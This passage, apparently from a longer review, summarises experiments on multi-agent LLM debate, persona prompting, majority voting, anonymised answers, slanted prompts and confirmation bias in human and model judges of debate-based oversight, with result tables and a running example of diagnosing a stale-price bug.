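An opponent in the same session is easier to set up, since the developer can ask the model to consider both sides before it answers. *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) partly compares opposing perspectives in one prompt with opposing perspectives in separate calls, but it measures social stereotypes, not confirmation bias.

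In one of their questions, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a cab on a phone, and the model has to answer who was uncomfortable using it. With no other information, the right answer is that nobody can tell. Another version adds that the grandson was struggling with the app, so the right answer is the grandson. A model that relies on a stereotype about age may choose the grandfather in both versions.

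In the full method, the model answers separately as a member of each group and as a neutral person. Each persona then reads all the answers and revises its own, usually for three rounds. Finally, the model reads the revised answers without a persona and decides. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The bias score is zero if the model favours neither stereotyped nor counter-stereotyped answers.

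| Arrangement | Accuracy when the text leaves the answer open | Accuracy when the text gives the answer | Average bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 60.1% | 90.0% | 0.074 |
| Both groups' perspectives in one prompt | 53.6% | 86.0% | 0.083 |
| An answer, then a request to reconsider from both perspectives | 73.1% | 70.8% | 0.076 |
| Separate persona calls that read one another | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.058 |

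Putting both perspectives in one prompt made the model slightly worse on all three measures. Asking it to reconsider helped when the answer wasn't in the text but lowered its score by 19 points when it was, a clear case of overcorrection. The model did best overall with separate calls.

That result doesn't show that isolation was responsible. Unlike the single prompt, the full method also has a neutral persona, runs for several rounds and produces many more words of reasoning. Removing the neutral persona lowered average accuracy from 89.0% to 77.8%. Separate answers alone were not enough, since the model relied more on stereotypes when it decided without letting the personas read one another's answers than when it decided after one round of exchange.

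None of these experiments compares instructing a separate session to refute the hypothesis with giving the same instruction to the session that proposed it. A small change to the 2-4-6 task could allow that comparison. After the model guesses a rule, either the same session or a new one would choose the next triple. The new session would receive only the guess and the earlier test results. Running each arrangement with and without an instruction to refute the guess would separate the effect of the instruction from that of the new session.

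The scoring would also have to change. Jhaveri and colleagues count an episode as solved if the model states the correct rule at any turn, even if it later abandons that rule. Scoring the last guess instead would show whether an opponent only helps the model reject wrong rules or also leads it to abandon correct ones.

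## Debate and critique among instances that read each other

Instances in a debate can answer each other, unlike the two sessions in a matched pair. This lets one instance correct another, but it also lets one mislead the rest.

### Group debate and judged debate

In *group debate*, several instances answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and reported gains for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies. Liang and colleagues proposed a version in the same year to encourage divergent thinking. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, set out the original procedure:

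1. Each instance answers the question without seeing any other answer.
2. Each instance reads the others' answers and reasoning from the round before, then keeps or changes its own answer. The instances can repeat this step.
3. The instances vote, and the most common answer wins.

During the first step, the instances share only the question. If the question includes the developer's suspicion about the cache, they all start with that suspicion. If only one instance has read the suspicion, the others stay blind to it until the second step, when they can pick it up from that instance's answer. An answer such as "The cache keeps prices for too long" leaks the suspicion even if it doesn't mention the developer.

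*Judged debate* has a different purpose. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 for a judge who has to check the answers of a more capable model:

1. Two instances of the model take opposite answers to a question.
2. They argue, and each can reply to what the other has said.
3. The judge reads the arguments and chooses an answer.

Here both debaters know the hypothesis from the start, and one must attack it. If the supporter says that prices correct themselves after ten minutes because the cache expires, the opponent can reply that the database also runs ten minutes behind. The judge may not be able to check the code, so the method depends on true arguments being easier to defend than false ones. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight*, describe the ideal judge as one who has no prior leaning and doesn't know which answer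 the model favours, so a judge who has read "I think the cache causes this bug" fails both conditions.

### Three instances and two rounds

Suppose a lagging database is causing stale prices, and three instances look for the cause. In the first round, A and B blame the cache because it keeps prices for ten minutes, while C blames the database. A vote at this point would choose the cache by two to one.

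Suppose C reports that it switched off the cache and still saw an old price. A and B read this in the second round and change their answers because their cache theory can't explain it. C reads their two arguments for the cache but keeps its answer because its test result contradicts them. All three now vote for the database.

Now suppose C has run no test and writes only that the database may be running behind. A and B agree, so they keep their answers. C reads their two confident reports about the ten-minute setting and switches, so all three vote for the cache.

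The vote would have been wrong in this second case even without the exchange, but the developer would have seen a split and might have asked for a test. After the exchange, the developer sees three matching reports, one of which only repeats the other two. C has also counted the ten-minute setting twice, because A and B both relied on it.

### Correction and conformity

An exchange helps the average instance if it repairs more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. If a share p of the instances are right beforehand, r is the probability that a wrong instance becomes right, and v is the probability that a right one becomes wrong, the share that is right changes by

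(1 − p)r − pv.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured these rates in teams of ten copies of a small open model. The teams answered difficult mathematics problems and exam questions in subjects such as physics and accounting. In the second and third rounds, each copy read the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine. The last column of the table applies the formula to a starting accuracy of 50%.

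| Model and task | Right answers spoiled (v) | Wrong answers repaired (r) | Change in accuracy from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 6.9% | 18.8% | +6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 10.9% | 8.0% | −1 point |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 70.0% | 10.7% | −30 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exam questions | 12.9% | 18.9% | +3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exam questions | 21.4% | 15.8% | −3 points |
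| Ministral-3-8B, exam questions | 14.8% | 17.7% | +1 point |

Ministral's 70% may be due to a token limit. On the mathematics problems, each copy could write at most 350 tokens, with the final answer after the reasoning. The published token counts work out to about 338 per copy in debate, so many answers may have been cut off before they were complete. The rates also include changes that a copy would have made on a second attempt without reading another copy's answer.

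The copies tended to follow the majority. In five of the six combinations, they adopted the most common answer from the previous round between 58% and 86% of the time. These rates include moves to a correct answer, so they measure conformity, not error. The rate was high even when each copy read few others. On mathematics, Qwen's rate was 69.4% when each copy read two others and 73.4% when it read nine.

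A team can get worse even when its members improve, because a vote works best when errors are independent. Suppose three instances are each right 60% of the time on two-way questions, independently of one another. A majority is right with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%.

If an exchange raises each instance's accuracy to 63% but makes all three agree every time, the vote is right only 63% of the time. Something similar may have happened with Qwen. Its copies corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, but the debating teams were less accurate than teams whose copies each revised alone. On average, 83.5% of the copies agreed on one answer to a mathematics problem with debate, compared with 73.0% without it.

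### Debate compared with voting

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested what the exchange adds by comparing the vote after a debate with a vote on independent answers. It used five copies of a model on seven sets of questions. The table gives the average accuracy when every copy read all the others' answers.

| Arrangement | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One instance | 72.1% | 62.0% |
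| Vote on five independent answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of exchange | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Debate had the advantage of more computation, since two rounds of exchange need 15 answers per question and an independent vote needs five, but it still did worse on average. For Qwen, the whole two-round deficit came from arithmetic, where voting got 99% right and debate 76%. On the other six sets, Qwen averaged 73.2% with voting and 73.4% with debate. Llama's deficit remained at about 2.5 points without arithmetic.

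Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each instance has a belief about every possible answer and samples its reply from those beliefs. When it reads the other replies, it adds one unit of belief for each vote that an answer received. Suppose an instance has 6 units on the right answer and 4 on the wrong one, and so do two others. On average, 60% of the three replies are right, so the expected belief after one exchange is

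(6 + 3 × 0.6) / (10 + 3) = 60%.

Any one debate can move the belief up or down, but the average stays where it started, which makes the process a *martingale*. The proof assumes that instances count votes without judging the arguments. An instance that can recognise C's cache test as good evidence will move towards the right answer more often than away from it, so the result no longer holds. In the experiments, however, the average accuracy of individual instances stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the model predicts.

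Choi and colleagues also changed the rules so that instances kept an answer once it matched the majority, or sometimes copied the majority's answer. This raised Qwen's two-round average from 73.3% to about 76%, still slightly below the simple vote. A version that froze any correct answer did much better than voting, but it requires already knowing the correct answer.

Ferreira and colleagues tested 23 small open models. For each, they compared a three-round debate among three copies with a majority vote on nine independent answers, so both methods used nine answers.

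| Task | One instance | Debate | Vote on nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate outperformed a single instance on three of the four tasks, but was no better than voting on any of them. Only the 2.3-point deficit on common-sense questions was larger than chance would explain. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because the instances had to read one another's answers.

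A technical fault at first made debate look worse. Some transcripts exceeded the models' context limits without triggering an error, so part of the debate was missing. Fixing this removed a 1.8-point deficit. Other experiments may have the same fault, particularly those with many rounds or models that reason at length.

Bertalanič and Fortuna compared debate with two arrangements besides a vote on separate answers. In one, ten copies of a model revised their own answers twice without reading anyone else's, and then voted. These teams produced as many answers as the debating ones. In the other, each copy read other copies' reasoning about unrelated questions, to check whether a longer prompt alone would change the results.

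| Model and task | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exam questions | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exam questions | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, exam questions | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |

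Revising alone was at least as good as debate in every row, though Llama's differences could be due to chance. It also used less than half as many tokens. Qwen did better after reading solutions to unrelated problems than after reading solutions to the same problem. Some of the unrelated solutions may have contained useful methods, but the copies could not adopt their answers.

### Where debate does better

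Debate has some small advantages over voting. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, Qwen answered between 219 and 222 of 272 professional medicine questions correctly with every form of debate, and 216 with voting. When the copies of Qwen had roles such as doctor and psychologist, the best form of debate got 229 right and voting got 224. Both models also gained one to three points from group debate when they predicted which chatbot response people had preferred.

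Assigning roles to instances doesn't reliably help. Ferreira and colleagues gave instances eccentric personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans, and accuracy mostly fell. With three nearly identical personas, accuracy on the common-sense questions was 7.3 points lower than in ordinary debate, and more varied personas generally lowered it less. The personas therefore seem to have caused the harm, and varying them recovered some of the lost accuracy.

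Exchange looks more useful between different models than between copies of one model. In ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% for a vote on the first answers to 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed flat. Mixed teams also overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for copies of one model. But voting on the same number of independent answers worked slightly better here too. Across 80 mixed teams of three, debate averaged 88.4%, while a vote on nine independent answers from the same models averaged 89.4%.

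*HCP-MAD* (2026), which proposes a method for mixed models, reports a result that favours letting some voters read the debate. On difficult science questions, a final vote that combined readers of the debate with independent voters was right 54.04% of the time, compared with 52.53% for independent voters alone. If the test used the standard set of 198 questions, the difference is three questions.

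Averages can also hide effects that cancel out. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate beat voting only slightly under a matched budget, with many wins and losses on individual questions. Predicting the wins would be valuable, but the signals available before a debate identified questions on which it would be safe, not those on which it would be useful.

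Almost all these tests used small models and questions with short answers, and gave every instance the same information. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because leading ones have little room to improve on such questions. Research on judged debate, including work by Khan and colleagues in 2024, found the clearest gains when the debaters knew something that the judge did not. The web shop can be similar. If one instance has run a test that the others haven't, its report gives them new evidence, which the martingale model leaves out.

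### Hiding who wrote each answer

An instance in a group debate usually reads its own previous answer under one label and the others' answers under another. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested whether those labels affect its next answer. They paired each instance with one other copy and looked only at cases where the two had disagreed:

conformity = P(new answer = the other's previous answer | they disagreed)

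obstinacy = P(new answer = own previous answer | they disagreed).

The two don't have to add up to 1, because an instance can choose a third answer. The gap between them is

Δ = conformity − obstinacy.

A positive gap means instances switch to the other answer more often than they keep their own. Some switching is justified, since the other answer may be better. But the instances are copies with the same prompt, so neither should give better answers on average. If an instance judged both answers by their content alone, the average gap would be about zero.

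The researchers then removed the labels and showed the two answers in random order. On the professional medicine questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the conformity of Qwen2.5-32B fell from 0.800 to 0.512 and its obstinacy rose from 0.192 to 0.488. The gap between the two fell from 0.608 to 0.024, and Choi and colleagues call this drop of 0.584 the *identity bias coefficient*. The coefficient was positive in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, so the labels usually made instances defer to the other answer. Both exceptions came from Mistral 7B, one of them on school mathematics problems, where the labels made it favor its own answer.

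The coefficient may include an effect of order as well as identity. When the answers were labelled, an instance always read its own first and the other last, just before the request for an update, whereas unlabelled answers appeared in random order. If models favour the answer they read last, random order would reduce the gap even if they ignored the labels. A condition with labelled answers in random order would separate the two effects.

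Labels had large effects in debate, while stating who wrote a patch hardly changed its rating in a review. This may be because the debate prompt asks for a new answer rather than a score, and identifies the other answer as someone else's opinion.

With the labels hidden, Qwen2.5-32B switched from a right answer to a wrong one 64.3% less often on the medical questions, and from a wrong answer to a right one 14.9% less often. Overall accuracy remained largely unchanged for the three models compared. These rates cover only cases where instances disagree, and a vote may already have overruled some of the errors. Choi and colleagues also prove that anonymity leaves the martingale in place, so their model predicts no systematic gain in accuracy.

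Anonymity can hide useful information if one instance knows more than the others. In a test with assigned roles, hiding the roles reduced conformity to both a "doctor" and a general assistant by one third. The two roles were about equally accurate, so the test doesn't show what would happen if a real expert's role were hidden. In the web shop, the developer could remove the names but keep the record of what each instance checked, so that a report based on a test still stands out from a guess.

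### When every debater receives the same slanted question

Removing names can't remove a suspicion that every instance received at the start. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, studied this problem with differently worded versions of the same question. One concerned MSG, a flavour enhancer that many people wrongly believe to be harmful in small amounts:

- The neutral version asks what current evidence concludes about its effects on health.
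- The correctly biased version asks which studies confirm that it is safe.
- The incorrectly biased version asks which health risks scientists have proven it to cause.

On 817 questions about common misconceptions, Mistral 7B answered 64.2% correctly with the original wording, 65.9% with the correct bias and 58.9% with the incorrect one. Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini scored 27.0%, 34.4% and 20.0%, respectively. Llama 3.1 8B gained about four points from the correct bias but lost nothing from the incorrect one.

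Kim and Torr describe a prompt as shifting the weight that a model gives to different hidden interpretations θ of the question:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ_θ p(answer | prompt, θ) p(θ | prompt).

Copies of a model that receive the same slanted prompt are biased in the same direction. When they exchange answers, each reads more text shaped by the same bias. A vote can make the problem worse. If the slant lowers each copy's chance of being right on a two-way question from 70% to 40%, the chance that the majority of five independent answers is right falls from 84% to 32%.

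Their alternative, Mixture of Latent Concept Experts (MoLaCE), works inside one model. It has three steps:

1. Kim and Torr feed the model pairs of prompts that differ in slant, record its internal activations in a middle layer and average the differences. The result is a direction v that roughly corresponds to the slant.
2. They create seven variants of the model by adding different multiples of v to its activations, h ← h + αv, with α from −3 to 3. Some variants push against the slant and others push with it.
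3. For each token, they average the variants' probabilities, with weights that depend on how closely the prompt matches v.

They compared this with a two-round debate among four copies, using a different pair of slants. One asked for evidence supporting a view, and the other for evidence challenging it. The paper's examples are inconsistent about which of these it calls positive. Each cell below gives accuracy on the misconception questions with the original, positive and negative wording.

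| Arrangement | Phi-3 Mini | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 27.0% / 40.0% / 21.2% | 64.2% / 56.9% / 52.1% | 48.8% / 51.7% / 42.7% |
| Group debate | 30.3% / 28.3% / 17.2% | 60.6% / 43.4% / 37.4% | 33.3% / 26.3% / 28.3% |
| MoLaCE | 45.1% / 39.2% / 43.3% | 74.2% / 81.2% / 79.2% | 51.1% / 55.2% / 52.1% |

Mistral's score fell about 12 points from the original to the negative wording with one answer, and about 23 points with debate. This fits the argument that copies reinforce a shared slant. But every debate figure in the table corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 99, which suggests a much smaller sample than the 817 questions the single models answered. With 99 questions, each figure has a margin of error of up to about 10 points.

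The debates may also have been unusually poor. They lowered accuracy on neutral MMLU questions by 9 to 14 points, whereas Ferreira and colleagues found a gain of 6.6 points on MMLU questions. On yes/no reading questions, debate raised the scores of Phi and Mistral by about 11 points with neutral wording and by similar amounts with slanted wording. Slanted wording barely changed single answers to these questions, so debate had almost no bias to correct.

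MoLaCE raised Mistral's accuracy by 10 points even with the original wording, so some of its gain probably doesn't come from removing a slant. MoLaCE's answers could also be longer than the single model's. The method needs access to a model's activations, which companies that sell access to closed models don't normally give. Developers using such a model can still give the debaters a neutral question, but Kim and Torr didn't compare that remedy with MoLaCE.

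### What the judge already believes

A judge can receive a balanced debate and still reach a biased verdict. Suppose the arguments double the odds of the database relative to the cache. A judge who starts at 60% for the cache, which the developer's record of 60% reliability justifies, ends with odds of 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 to 1 for the cache, or 43%, and chooses the database. A judge who let the developer's message raise the starting figure to 85% ends at about 74% and chooses the cache. Both judges gave the debate the same weight. A judge with confirmation bias would also give less weight to the arguments for the database.

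Recchia and colleagues studied people judging a model's answers while knowing that it was usually right. In a preliminary experiment, 192 participants each answered four difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. Half of them also saw an argument the model had written for each choice. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. Participants who saw the paired arguments were right 73% of the time, and those who didn't were right 69% of the time. The researchers call the pairs "one-turn debates", but neither side replied to the other, so the experiment provides little evidence about debates with rebuttals.

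The main experiment had 106 freelancers answer 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, a participant

1. estimated the probability of each answer,
2. read GPT-4's answer, knowing that such answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time",
3. gave a new estimate,
4. spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, and
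5. gave a final estimate.

Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Participants with the questions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so participants could have done as well by accepting every answer without research.

After their research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases, so the research somewhat helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Several explained that they had found nothing that contradicted the model. That is weak evidence that an answer is right if the search was unlikely to find a contradiction, and experts judged that only 39% of GPT-4's research questions on its wrong answers would lead a layperson towards the right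 answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias. The experiment supports that explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of the bias, because every participant saw GPT-4's answer before starting the research. The questions were also hard enough that an unbiased search might have turned up misleading evidence. A comparison group that researched the questions without seeing the answer would have shown how much of the error came from seeing it.

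The researchers knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method such as debate than by consulting a leading model that chose which answer to defend. Earlier studies in which debate succeeded, including those of Khan and colleagues, used a weaker comparison in which a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who simply trusts that adviser is right only half the time, so debate has much more room to help than when the adviser is usually right.
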